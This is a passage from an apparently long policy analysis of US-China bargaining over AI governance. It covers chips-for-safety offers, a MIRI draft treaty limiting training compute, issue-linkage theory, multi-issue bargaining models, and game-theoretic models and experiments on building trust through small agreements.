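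Two American essays from 2024 described a bargain in more detail, to be offered from a position of strength. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would build a lead in AI, partly by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries in return for their support, until its remaining rivals were better off accepting the same terms than competing. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that the United States should approach China once it was clear that the United States would win. In return for accepting rules on safety and non-proliferation, China would receive a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

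Both essays link benefits to restraint, but they use chips in the opposite way from chips for safety, because the coalition withholds chips to reach a position from which it can make its offer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists both essays among the plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents". Amodei still supported withholding chips in January 2025, when he argued that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek made export controls more important.

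Both offers are hard to believe. China would have to trust the United States to share the benefits after winning, when it would have the least need to do so. The plans also assume a decisive US lead, but Sacks estimated the lead at only a few months.

### A comprehensive bargain

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that regards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. They drafted a full treaty to stop anyone from building it until developers can do so safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Its members would accept:

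- a ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ computing operations, with American and Chinese inspectors approving any run above $10^{22}$
- monitoring of every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025
- tracking of new AI chips from the factory onwards
- a ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring
- enforcement that starts with diplomacy and sanctions and could end in sabotage or military strikes

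The limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best when the institute drafted the treaty, took about three times as much computing as the ban would allow.

The connection between training and research is substantive in Haas's sense. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. Since $3^4$ is 81, four more years of such progress would let a developer do with a little over $10^{22}$ operations what takes $10^{24}$ today. A ceiling on computing would soon do little to limit capability unless research slowed too, so a government that negotiated the two separately and obtained only the ceiling would gain a few years at most.

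The draft also contains a form of chips for safety. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other but not to outsiders. This is participation linkage, and the drafters describe it as an incentive to join. China could buy chips that the United States now withholds, but inspectors would watch how it used them. In the worked example, this monitoring might reduce the American loss from chip access from 7 towards 2, because chips that nobody can use to train a frontier model shift the balance of power less. The rules on chipmaking equipment are tighter, because a country could build up its factories as a member and then leave. Washington and Beijing would both have to approve each sale.

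The treaty covers AI comprehensively but does not settle every dispute between the two powers. Nearly everything that its members would give and receive concerns AI. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would have a separate arrangement, modelled on the one that lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

It would not begin as a package either. The drafters outline five stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario:

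1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin tracking chips and sharing limited information.
2. They set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to verify them.
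4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and preparing society for it.

Xiao and Kimmel could both support most of the first two stages. Their main disagreement with the plan is over the later stages, when the hard issues have to be negotiated together because each limit depends on the others.

The provisions on inspection and withdrawal look weak. Inspectors could visit a suspected secret site only if the governing council agreed unanimously. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, although each would continue its own intelligence work. A country that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. If it complied, it would gain little by leaving, but a great power might well refuse. The drafters admit that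 barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective and point to North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

They also concede that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty and that neither government is yet worried enough to sign. Their case depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side expects if there is no deal. Leaders who believed that racing carried even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would see almost any workable treaty as a gain. Without that belief, they would be giving up a great deal, and adding more issues to the package wouldn't change their view of the risk.

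### When threats across issues work

In all these proposals, the linked issue is a reward. A government can also make a threat, for example to tighten chip controls unless China accepts testing. In China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), the student Charlie Andrade takes three conditions for such leverage from William Norris, an expert on economic security at Texas A&M University:

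- **Asymmetry.** The government making the threat needs the goods or the trade less than its target does.
- **No substitutes.** The target cannot buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price.
- **A proportionate demand.** The target can afford to give what the other side is asking for. No economic pressure will make a state give up an interest it considers existential.

Andrade thinks that American tariffs and export controls of the past decade met none of these conditions. Intel, Qualcomm and other American chipmakers earned more in China than at home, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earth minerals, since it controls about 70 percent of the world's supply. China's share of American imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as companies turned to countries such as Vietnam and Mexico. The implicit demand was also too large,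 because Beijing had made self-sufficiency in advanced manufacturing a national goal.

The evidence on substitutes is stronger for tariffs than for chips. A company can move phone assembly to Vietnam far more easily than China can replace the best AI processors. Even so, Chinese suppliers' growing share of their home market suggests that the threat of chip controls is weakening, and each new control gives those suppliers more reason to improve. China's leverage over rare earths may meet the conditions better, at least until other countries open enough mines and refineries.

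The third condition is the most useful for AI. Washington might succeed if it threatened to withhold chips unless China tested whether a model can help make a biological weapon, because China can run such tests without falling behind. The same threat would probably fail if Washington demanded an end to frontier training, because that training is what China wants the chips for.

An offer can succeed where a threat would fail, because an exchange does not require one side to be more dependent than the other. But an offer is also worth less to a side that has good substitutes. If better Chinese chips reduced the value of American access from 6 to 1 in the worked example, the package would leave China at −2 + 1 = −1, and China would refuse it. Supporters of trading chips for safety therefore have reason to seek a deal before Chinese chips improve that much.

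Andrade instead thinks the two countries can build a channel for notifying each other of incidents without any leverage, because both are vulnerable to an AI catastrophe. He wants such narrow mechanisms in place before either government discusses a grand bargain. This is consistent with the theory of exchange, since both countries would agree to the channel without linking it to other issues.

### Blackmail and overload

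Critics of linkage often see it as blackmail, and its history partly supports them. Tollison and Willett thought that most of the well-publicised proposals came from countries trying to extend their power over one issue to others. President Nixon, for instance, got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since the Second World War. Yet he and his adviser Henry Kissinger refused to link security and trade in the same way against Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea.

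Weak states can also use linkage, since a state with little influence on any one issue may do better by combining several. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* quotes Haas, who attributed the package in those negotiations to weak states, which had first used the strategy in United Nations trade talks.

A fair test is whether a government is withholding something it would otherwise have been glad to agree to. A government fails this test if it refuses a warning line it would otherwise accept in order to get chips, but Washington can legitimately offer chips it would otherwise keep in return for tests that Beijing would otherwise refuse. The two governments may still disagree about the starting point for judging this. Washington regards easing the chip controls as a concession, but Beijing can reply that the controls were the original wrong and that it should not have to give anything up to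 have them removed.

McGuire's worry that concessions would encourage China to hold back safety measures is harder to dismiss. The best reply is to offer concessions only for measures that China would clearly not take for its own benefit. This rule excludes most of the measures that are easy to agree on, and it may be difficult to apply because China knows its own intentions better than the United States does.

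The other common objection is that linkage overloads the talks. Sebenius warned that adding issues can create unintended complexity and unforeseen connections, raise costs and require more information. The seven issues on the AI agenda form 21 possible pairs, and negotiators looking for trades would need some idea of how each government values one issue against another. Chip specialists, nuclear planners and biosecurity officials rarely have to make such comparisons. Carraro and Marchiori note that the pioneers of the theory themselves emphasised the higher cost of linked negotiations.

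Supporters of linkage can answer that most of these pairs don't matter, because a package needs only enough issues to leave each side with a gain. In the worked example, two are enough. Negotiators may add others that are linked in substance, as research is to a training ceiling, but they would include farm trade or tariffs only to make up for a side's loss.

Climate talks offer some evidence for both sides. In *Fra konflikt til kompromis*, Jepsen (2011) concluded that linkage in the then most recent rounds had helped countries agree on technology, deforestation, adaptation and finance, but had contributed less to agreement on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The comparison with AI is loose because those talks involved many more countries, but emission cuts were the costly restraint at the centre of the negotiations, much as a training ceiling would be in talks on AI.

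## What is lost or gained by bargaining one issue at a time

Whether a package is worth its extra complexity depends partly on how much two governments lose by settling each issue separately. In the +6/−2 example they lose the whole gain, because each half leaves one of them worse off. Even when governments can agree on every issue separately, they may do worse than if they had traded concessions across issues.

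### Two issues that the sides weigh differently

Suppose A and B have to divide X and Y, and can split each in any proportion. X and Y could again be the speed and detail of reports on AI incidents. All of X is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and all of Y is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. If they reach no agreement, both get zero.

If A and B apply the Nash bargaining solution to X alone and A receives a share $x$, the product of their gains is $3x(1-x)$. This is largest when $x$ is one half, so they split X equally. They split Y equally for the same reason. A gains 1.5 from X and 0.5 from Y, for a total of 2, and B's total is also 2.

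If they bargain over both at once, and $y$ is A's share of Y, the solution maximises

$$(3x + y)\,\big[(1-x) + 3(1-y)\big].$$

The maximum is at $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, so A takes all of X, B takes all of Y, and each gets 3. Separate bargaining leaves each side with a third less than it could have had, even though both issues were split evenly.

The loss from bargaining separately comes entirely from the difference between the two sides' priorities. Suppose A values X at $w$ and Y at $4-w$, B's values are the reverse, and $w$ is at least 2. Separate bargaining gives each side 2 whatever $w$ is, and joint bargaining gives each side $w$. The gain from linking is therefore $w - 2$, which is 1 when $w$ is 3 but only 0.2 when $w$ is 2.2. The gain disappears when the sides have the same priorities, whether each cares equally about both issues or both value X at 3 and Y at 1.

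After bargaining separately, the parties can still recover this value if they can reopen the first agreement. After splitting both issues in half, A could offer its half of Y for B's half of X, and both would rise from 2 to 3. Busch and Horstmann (1999), in *The Game of Negotiations*, point out that reopening a settled issue counts as bad faith in collective bargaining, and suggest that both parties may even gain from committing to a rule against it. Some agreements are also physically hard to reopen, such as a sale of chips that have already arrived.

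### When a first agreement changes the last one

Even if both sides are free to improve on a first agreement, it can change how they divide the later gains, because it replaces "no deal" as the disagreement point. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, worked out which bargaining rules avoid this. Let $\mu(T, d)$ be the deal that a rule selects from a set of possible deals $T$ when the disagreement point is $d$, and let $S$ be a smaller set of deals contained in $T$. The step-by-step condition is

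$$\mu(T, d) = \mu\big(T, \mu(S, d)\big).$$

The sides can first agree on something from the smaller set, treat that agreement as their fallback, and still reach the same final deal they would have reached by bargaining over everything from the start.

Together with some standard conditions, this requirement leaves only the proportional solutions. Under a proportional solution, the two sides fix a ratio for their gains in advance, such as one to one, and take the largest gains available in that ratio. Each successive agreement adds to their gains in the same ratio.

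A variant of the example shows that the Nash solution fails the condition. Suppose A and B can make side payments once both issues are open, so they can divide the total of 6 however they like. Bargaining over everything at once gives them 3 each. But if they first settle X alone, without payments, A gets 1.5 and B gets 0.5. Those gains become the new disagreement point, and the remaining 4 units are split equally, so A ends up with 3.5 and B with 2.5. Settling X first therefore gives A half a unit more than bargaining over both issues together.

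Under a rule of equal gains, A would have received only a quarter of X in the first step, worth 0.75 to A, and B would have received the other three quarters, also worth 0.75 to B. They would then share the remaining 4.5 equally and finish with 3 each, as before.

The Nash solution goes wrong here because it is calculated without comparing A's gains with B's. It splits X in half even though that gives A three times as much as B, and the imbalance carries over into the next round. A proportional solution avoids the problem by comparing those gains, but then somebody has to decide how many units of American benefit equal one unit of Chinese benefit, and there is no accepted scale for that.

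Agreeing on a rough ratio for dividing gains would help two governments most when they don't know what they will be able to agree on later. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* shows that under a proportional solution, which keeps the ratio of gains fixed, they can always find an interim deal that benefits both and leaves the final outcome unchanged, whichever options open up. Without such a ratio, a government may resist a small, harmless agreement because it worries about starting the next negotiation from a weaker position.

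*Bargaining with an Agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2003) models bargaining in which the set of possible deals expands continuously and each agreement becomes the fallback for the next. The solution depends only on how each side ranks the deals, so it requires no common scale for comparing their gains. But the model takes the agenda as given, and governments often fight over the agenda.

### When the deals take effect

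Nash and Kalai describe which deal the sides should reach, but not how they make offers. Most later work on agendas builds on a model the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. In that model, one side makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or waits a period and makes a counteroffer. Each period of delay multiplies the value of any deal by the discount factor $\delta$. If the sides are dividing a single thing and are equally patient, the side that offers first gets $1/(1+\delta)$ of it, or about 53 percent when $\delta$ is 0.9.

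With two issues, it matters a great deal whether each agreement takes effect immediately or only after the sides have settled everything. The table shows the 3-and-1 example under three procedures, with an invented discount factor of 0.9. In separate talks, A makes the first offer on X and B on Y. In the other two procedures, A makes the first offer.

| Procedure | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
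| Separate talks, and each deal takes effect at once | 2.05 | 2.05 | 4.11 |
| Offers that cover both issues | 3.08 | 2.77 | 5.85 |
| One issue at a time, and nothing takes effect until both are settled | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The last two rows follow from the model in *One Thing at a Time* (Tiedemann, 2009), where two sides with mirrored priorities know each other's preferences. When they bargain over one issue at a time, A first asks for all of X. B can safely agree, because A gets no benefit from X until they have also settled Y. B then asks for all of Y. If A refused, the best counteroffer that B would accept a period later would give A a tenth of Y. That would bring A's total to 3.1, but the delay makes it worth only 2.79 today, so A accepts B's demand and gets 3.

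In the model, two governments can discuss two issues one at a time without losing anything, as long as neither result takes effect until both issues are settled. The issues still form a package, even though no single offer covers both. Many diplomats work on the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, and the model gives a reason for doing so.

The package offer yields a slightly smaller total because A uses the advantage of going first to keep a thirteenth of Y, which B values more. This effect grows as the sides become less patient. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first to offer would get about 3.43 under the package and the other 1.71. Two governments would both prefer to take one issue at a time if they did not know which of them would make the first offer, but a government that knew it would go first would prefer the package.

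Tiedemann was partly answering *The importance of the agenda in bargaining* (Fershtman, 1990), which reaches a less encouraging conclusion. Fershtman also assumes that the sides rank the issues differently, settle them in sequence and receive nothing until the end, but in his model chance decides who makes the first offer on each issue. The side that moves first then prefers to open with the issue it cares less about, and the outcome wastes value. If both sides rank the issues alike, the order affects only how much each of them gets. This could explain why negotiators spend so long arguing about the agenda.

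A side can gain by starting with the issue it cares less about, as an example from Tiedemann shows. Each side puts a weight of 0.58 on its favourite issue and 0.42 on the other, and the discount factor is 0.9. A prefers X but opens with Y, which B prefers, and lets B have 83 percent of it. B now has a lot to lose from delay, so it lets A have 89 percent of X. A ends up with 0.586 and B with 0.528, whereas each would have had 0.58 if both had taken their favourite issue. A's gain is tiny and much smaller than B's loss. In Tiedemann's version, however, this happens only if the sides are patient (a discount factor above roughly 0.82) and their priorities are fairly similar (a weight below roughly 0.65 on the favourite issue). The 3-and-1 example, with a weight of 0.75, falls outside that range.

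Other models let each agreement take effect as soon as the sides reach it. Inderst, in *Multi-Issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda*, considers unrelated issues and finds that the order in which the sides negotiate them matters even when both sides are extremely patient. If the sides can choose which issues to include in an offer, they should usually offer packages, but other outcomes are possible, some with considerable delay.

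In and Serrano (2004) model bargaining in which the proposer may choose which issue to raise but can raise only one at a time. Tiedemann notes that this model has many equilibria (outcomes from which neither side would gain by changing its own strategy) when the two sides lose little by waiting. We therefore cannot predict from the theory who would benefit from the order of the issues, and some of the possible outcomes involve delay. Flamini, in *A Note on Agenda Restrictions in Multi-issue Bargaining*, adds an interval between settling one issue and starting on the next, and the model then has only one equilibrium. Fixed dates for successive rounds of negotiation might therefore make the outcome easier to predict.

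The strongest theoretical support for partial offers comes from Lang and Rosenthal (2001), in *Bargaining Piecemeal or All at Once?*. In their model, both sides have complete information and, as in Fershtman's model, implement nothing until the end. Lang and Rosenthal conclude that making an offer on only some of the issues can make sense in realistic settings, and that requiring every offer to cover every issue can hurt one side or both. Tiedemann cautions that this depends strongly on an assumption called nonconcavity, which roughly means that a compromise halfway between two deals can be worth less than the average of the two. The assumption is plausible for AI. Inspecting half of a country's data centres might provide much less than half the assurance of inspecting them all, because a developer could move a forbidden training run to the other half.

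Package offers also need protection against cherry-picking. Weinberger (2000) found, again by Tiedemann's account, that value can be wasted if the side receiving an offer can accept the part it likes and keep bargaining over the rest. If a Chinese delegation could accept the chips and reopen the testing terms, American negotiators would have little reason to offer the chips.

### When an issue is not ready

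The models so far assume that both issues can be negotiated from the start. *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining* (Acharya and Ortner, 2012) models a case in which the sides can resolve one of the two only at a future date. If one side cares more about the present issue and the other cares more about the future one, they may leave the present issue unsettled until they can negotiate both, because the side that cares more about the future issue wants to keep something to trade.

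Acharya and Ortner find that when partial agreements are possible, the two sides never leave an issue completely unresolved. They either settle part of the first issue and finish it when the second arises, or settle each issue in full as it arises. Chips and limits on training fit this pattern fairly well. China wants chips now, but the United States would value a training ceiling mainly once inspectors could check it, which may take years. A limited chip quota today, with more chips to come alongside a ceiling, would be a partial agreement. Either side could still go back on the deal, a commitment problem that the model excludes by assuming that both sides carry out what they have settled.

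### When neither side knows what the other wants

In practice, a government rarely knows how much its rival values each issue, and linkage gives each side a reason to mislead the other about its priorities. In the 3-and-1 example, if A falsely claims that Y matters to it one and a half times as much as X, the joint Nash solution based on that claim gives A all of X and a sixth of Y. A's real gain rises from 3 to about 3.17, and B's falls to 2.5.

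If B tells the mirror-image lie, the result is far worse. A now claims to care more about Y and B claims to care more about X, so the solution gives each side the issue it really cares less about, and each gets 1. Splitting each issue in half would have given each 2. Real negotiators would probably notice and swap issues, but bluffing can eliminate the gains that justified joint bargaining.

Bargaining over one issue at a time can also help a government show that it is not bluffing. Busch and Horstmann observe that some guides to negotiation recommend starting with easy issues, to build trust and momentum, while others recommend starting with hard ones, to show toughness. Busch and Horstmann call an issue easy if the sides can expect to settle it quickly. In their model, a buyer and a seller bargain over two goods. Both know what the first good is worth to the buyer, so it is the easy issue.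 Only the buyer knows whether the second is worth a lot or a little.

For example, suppose the first good is worth 1 to the buyer, the second is worth either 1.2 or 0.6, and the discount factor is 0.9. The second good is really worth 0.6, but the seller is almost certain that it is worth 1.2. If the buyer makes an offer on both goods, the seller still believes that the second is worth 1.2, so the buyer has to pay about 1.04 and gains 0.56. The buyer can instead offer 0.64 for the first good alone, well above the 0.47 that it would normally cost, and leave the second for later. The seller concludes from this willingness to wait that the second good is worth only 0.6 to the buyer, and then sells it for 0.32. The buyer's total gain, after allowing for the delay, is about 0.62.

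The seller has reason to believe the signal because an eager buyer would gain nothing by sending it. That buyer would overpay for the first good and then have to wait for the one it wanted more. The seller would have no such reason if the buyer could make the concession without giving anything up.

The best order again depends on when the agreements take effect. If each takes effect as soon as it is reached, it is best to start with the easy issue, so that the seller can use what it learns when the parties bargain over the hard one. If nothing takes effect until the end, the buyer may have to start with the larger issue, because a small one may not leave room for a big enough concession. If signalling would occur under both arrangements, the parties prefer each agreement to take effect as soon as they reach it.

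Busch and Horstmann credit Bac and Raff (1996) with first claiming that the choice of agenda can be a signal. But in a 1997 analysis, they found that Bac and Raff's model did not establish this claim. Sides in that model could signal just as well with offers that covered all the issues together, and they offered one issue at a time only because it spared them the losses from delay.

One argument for starting small doesn't depend on goodwill. If Washington thought that China was desperate for chips, Beijing could concede something it values on incident reports and leave chips for a later year. Washington would then have some evidence that Beijing could wait. This works only if Washington doesn't already believe that Beijing can wait, and China's growing domestic supply of chips may be enough to convince it without any concession.

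### Linking many similar decisions

Exaggeration is easier to control when the same kind of decision comes up many times. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2007), Jackson and Sonnenschein start with two people who must choose between options *a* and *b*. Each person may prefer either option, strongly (a value of 2) or mildly (a value of 1). When they disagree, the person with the stronger preference should win. But if asked, both will say their preference is strong, so the only fair method left is to toss a coin.

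Now suppose they disagree on two such decisions, and each cares more about a different one. With coin tosses, each can expect 1.5 in total. If each may declare a strong preference on only one decision, both have reason to pick the one they care about more, and each gets 2.

Jackson and Sonnenschein extend this to $K$ decisions of almost any kind. Each participant must report strong and mild preferences as often as each is expected to arise, and decisions are then made as if every report were true. A participant who uses a strong claim on a minor question has one fewer for a major one, so the best strategy is to be as truthful as the quota allows. Some errors remain because real preferences won't match the quota exactly, but the share of decisions affected shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Going from 100 decisions to 10,000 would cut that share to about a tenth of its earlier level.

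*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the 2007 paper's definition of approximate truthfulness, but the main theorem still holds. Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* presents a refined procedure for repeated bargains between a buyer and a seller that removes the losses much faster, at an exponential rate.

The theorem requires many similar decisions whose values are independent. Whoever sets the quota must know how often strong preferences occur. In the basic version, participants must also accept the results of all the decisions or none, since someone who could drop out of individual decisions might lie and then leave whenever the lie went badly. When the decisions are spread over time, participants must also be patient.

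The AI agenda as a whole is nothing like this, because its few issues differ enormously and the value of chips depends on what the sides decide about training. But some of the issues involve repeated decisions. Two governments with an inspection agreement might each make dozens of requests a year and be allowed to mark a quarter of them as high priority. Chip licences could work similarly, with Beijing ranking its companies' applications and Washington giving more weight to those at the top. A quota would be dangerous for emergency warnings, because no government should have to hold back an urgent warning to stay within it.

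### Which of these conditions AI talks meet

Testing and chips seem to meet the main condition for linkage, since the two governments came to Geneva in 2024 with very different priorities. Their priorities look much more alike on incident warnings and misuse by terrorists, so they would lose little by settling those issues separately. Some of the difference at Geneva may have been posturing, since each side had reason to exaggerate how much it needed its main demands met and how much it would sacrifice by meeting the other's.

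The models also show how long a delay joint bargaining is worth. In the 3-and-1 example, joint bargaining raises each side's gain from 2 to 3. If joint talks take $n$ years longer than separate ones, they are worthwhile only if $3\delta^n$ is greater than 2, where $\delta$ is the annual discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, the advantage is gone after four years, since $3 \times 0.9^4$ is about 1.97. With a factor of 0.7, it is gone after two. Governments that expect AI to transform the balance of power within a few years should use a low factor, so a package is worth waiting for only if negotiators can finish it quickly.

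This is a problem for Tiedemann's procedure, which keeps every agreement on hold until the last one is ready. Waiting would be reasonable for a chip quota and a set of testing rules, but it would work poorly for a warning line, because the accident the line is meant for could happen while negotiators are still arguing about chips.

Governments can limit the loss from separate talks by starting with agreements that they can easily reopen. Two governments can rewrite the terms of a warning line next year if they find a useful trade between speed and detail, but neither can take back chips it has already shipped. The case for bargaining jointly is therefore strongest for irreversible concessions like these, provided that the other side has something to offer in return and will still deliver it afterwards.

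## Whether keeping a small agreement shows that a larger one would be kept

Trust matters most for irreversible concessions, because the side that delivers first has to rely on the other to deliver later. Supporters of starting small expect easy agreements to create that trust, but Wheeler objects that keeping an easy promise is little evidence that a side will keep a hard one. Models of trust and laboratory experiments help show how far he is right.

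### How much trust a deal needs

The political scientist Andrew Kydd built the best-known model of this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it further in a 2005 book. In his model, a government is either trustworthy or untrustworthy. If its partner cooperates, a trustworthy government prefers to cooperate too, while an untrustworthy one prefers to take advantage. Each government knows its own type but not the other's, and its "trust" is the probability $p$ it assigns to the other being trustworthy.

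In a simplified version, $R$ is what a government gains if both sides keep an agreement, and $S$ is what it loses if it keeps the agreement and the other side breaks it. Cooperating makes sense if

$$pR - (1-p)S \ge 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge \frac{S}{R+S}.$$

Suppose the United States would gain 4 from a ceiling on AI training if China kept it, and lose 12 if China secretly broke it. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) The threshold for the chance that China is trustworthy is then 12/16, or 0.75. If American officials put that chance at 0.5, the ceiling has an expected value of 2 − 6 = −4, and they should refuse it.

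The threshold stays the same if a smaller deal reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion. A ceiling with a tenth of the effect would have an $R$ of 0.4 and an $S$ of 1.2, so the threshold would still be 0.75. A warning line can have a lower threshold because a government loses little if the other side misuses it. If a government gained 2 when both sides used the line honestly and lost 1 when the other side did not, the threshold would be one third.

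### What a kept promise shows

Now suppose the two governments agree on the warning line and China keeps its promise. A trustworthy China would always keep it, and an untrustworthy China would keep it with probability $q$. By Bayes' rule, trust after a kept promise is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)q}.$$

With trust of 0.5 at the start, the result depends entirely on $q$.

| Chance that an untrustworthy partner keeps the small agreement | Trust after it is kept | Does the training ceiling pass the 0.75 threshold? |
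|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.83 | Yes |
| 1 in 3 | 0.75 | Just |
| 1 in 2 | 0.67 | No |
| 9 in 10 | 0.53 | No |

Keeping an agreement that almost anybody would keep is therefore almost no evidence of a party's reliability. This is a serious problem for starting small, because the agreements that are easiest to sign are usually the easiest to keep. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is an extreme case. Each government already thought such control wise, so $q$ is probably close to 1, and years of compliance would be little evidence that they would keep a training ceiling.

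A government that keeps one easy promise because cheating isn't worth the trouble will probably keep the next ten for the same reason, so eleven kept promises are hardly better evidence of trustworthiness than one. Even if an untrustworthy China decided afresh each time, with a nine-in-ten chance of keeping its word, eleven kept promises in a row would raise trust only from 0.5 to just above 0.75.

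Breaking an easy agreement is much stronger evidence about a partner than keeping one. In this model a trustworthy government never breaks its word, so a single breach reduces trust to zero. In practice a trustworthy government might fail to answer a call because a duty officer was confused. If a trustworthy partner answers 95 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 90 percent, a missed call lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.33, which is still a bigger change than an answered call would produce.

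A government can reasonably accept an expected loss in exchange for a more revealing test. Suppose the first agreement is a training ceiling at a fraction $f$ of full size, and an untrustworthy China would keep it one time in five. The overall chance that China keeps it is 0.6, so the United States expects $0.6 \times 4f - 0.4 \times 12f = -2.4f$ from the trial itself. If China does keep it, the probability that China is trustworthy rises to 0.83, and the full ceiling has an expected value of about 1.33. Because this happens with probability 0.6, the option of moving to the full ceiling is worth 0.8 before the trial. The trial is therefore worth the risk as long as $f$ is below one third.

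### Why the first step cannot be too small

That calculation fixes $q$ at one in five whatever the size of the trial, but an untrustworthy government would choose when to cheat. It might give up a little now by keeping a small promise so that its partner will risk more later. Kydd's full model has two rounds for this reason. The first agreement has to be large enough that an untrustworthy government would give up a lot by keeping it, but small enough that a trustworthy government will still take the risk.

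*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tests the model in a laboratory, using payoffs that make these limits easy to calculate. In the second round, a trustworthy player earns a dollar if both cooperate, 67 cents for betraying a partner who cooperates, 33 cents if neither cooperates, and nothing for cooperating alone. For an untrustworthy player, the first two payoffs are swapped. The first round pays the same amounts multiplied by $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ measures the size of the first agreement relative to the second.

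An untrustworthy player who cooperates in the first round gives up $\alpha/3$ dollars, whatever the partner does. If the partner is trustworthy, which has probability $p$, the player can betray it in the second round and earn a dollar instead of a third of a dollar. Cooperating first is profitable if the expected gain, $2p/3$, is greater than $\alpha/3$, which means that $\alpha$ is less than $2p$.

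A trustworthy player who cooperates also expects to gain $2p/3$ in the second round, since two trustworthy players who have recognised each other earn a dollar each. In the first round it gains $\alpha/3$ if the partner is trustworthy and loses $\alpha/3$ if not. When trust is below one half, cooperating is worthwhile only if $\alpha$ is at most $2p/(1-2p)$. The first agreement therefore separates the two kinds of player when

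$$2p \le \alpha \le \frac{2p}{1-2p}.$$

If trust is one third, the first agreement has to be worth between two thirds and two times as much as the second. If trust is 0.1, the first has to be worth between 0.2 and 0.25 times as much. The range narrows as trust falls but never disappears. In a book that Yoder and Haynes quote, Kydd concluded that states that want only security can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

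The lower limit is a problem for most proposals to start small in AI. A warning line is worth so much less than a training ceiling that a government planning to cheat on the ceiling would willingly run the line honestly for years beforehand. A six-month limit on large training runs, to be followed by a longer one if both sides kept it, would come closer to the useful range, but it would be far harder to negotiate.

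### How fast the stakes should rise

If the stakes can rise many times, the first step can be small, because each step only has to be large relative to the next. The economist Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and a companion paper published in 2002 model two partners, each unsure of the other, who cooperate repeatedly while the stakes change. Watson found that trustworthy partners can establish cooperation however pessimistic they are at first. A smaller first stake reduces the loss from an initial betrayal but not the value of finding a good partner. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a relationship worth 20 justifies risking 1.

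The pace matters because an untrustworthy partner is always deciding whether to cheat now or wait for a better opportunity. Suppose that for each unit at stake it earns $b$ by keeping its promise and $g$ by cheating, after which all cooperation ends. If the stakes are $s_t$ in this round and $s_{t+1}$ in the next, and $\delta$ is its discount factor, it prefers to wait when

$$b s_t + \delta g s_{t+1} > g s_t, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{s_{t+1}}{s_t} > \frac{g-b}{\delta g}.$$

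With $b = 1$, $g = 4$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the ratio on the right is 1.5. If the stakes grow by less than half each round, the cheater does best by cheating at once, while little is at stake. If they double each round, the cheater keeps every promise until the stakes are near their peak. Raising the stakes too quickly therefore defeats the purpose of starting small, but raising them too slowly wastes years of cooperation between trustworthy partners.

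At the safe pace in this example, raising the stake from 1 to 10 takes six increases. With one increase a year, the governments would reach the full agreement after six years, which is a long time in a field where Sacks measured the American lead in months. They could shorten the rounds, but only if each round still offered a worthwhile gain from cheating and gave the other side time to notice it.

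Leaders may also find it hard to stick to the schedule. Once a partner has kept the first promise, trust is higher and both sides would like to skip ahead, for example after a successful summit. A dishonest partner who expects this has a reason to wait before cheating. In Watson's work, partners who can commit to a schedule learn quickly whom they are dealing with, but they learn more slowly when they can renegotiate it along the way.

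### What happens in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes ran their test at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all undergraduates. The computer made each player trustworthy or untrustworthy by assigning the payoffs above, and paired strangers at random. Players knew the chance that their partner was trustworthy (one third, one half or two thirds). The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess. The experiment produced 8,046 observations.

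Cooperating in a small first round was weak evidence that a player was trustworthy, as Kydd's model predicts. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, fewer than 60 percent of the players who cooperated in it were trustworthy, compared with about half of all players. When it was worth twice the second, nearly 85 percent of those who cooperated were trustworthy, but far fewer players took the risk of cooperating. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most in the second round when the first was of intermediate size.

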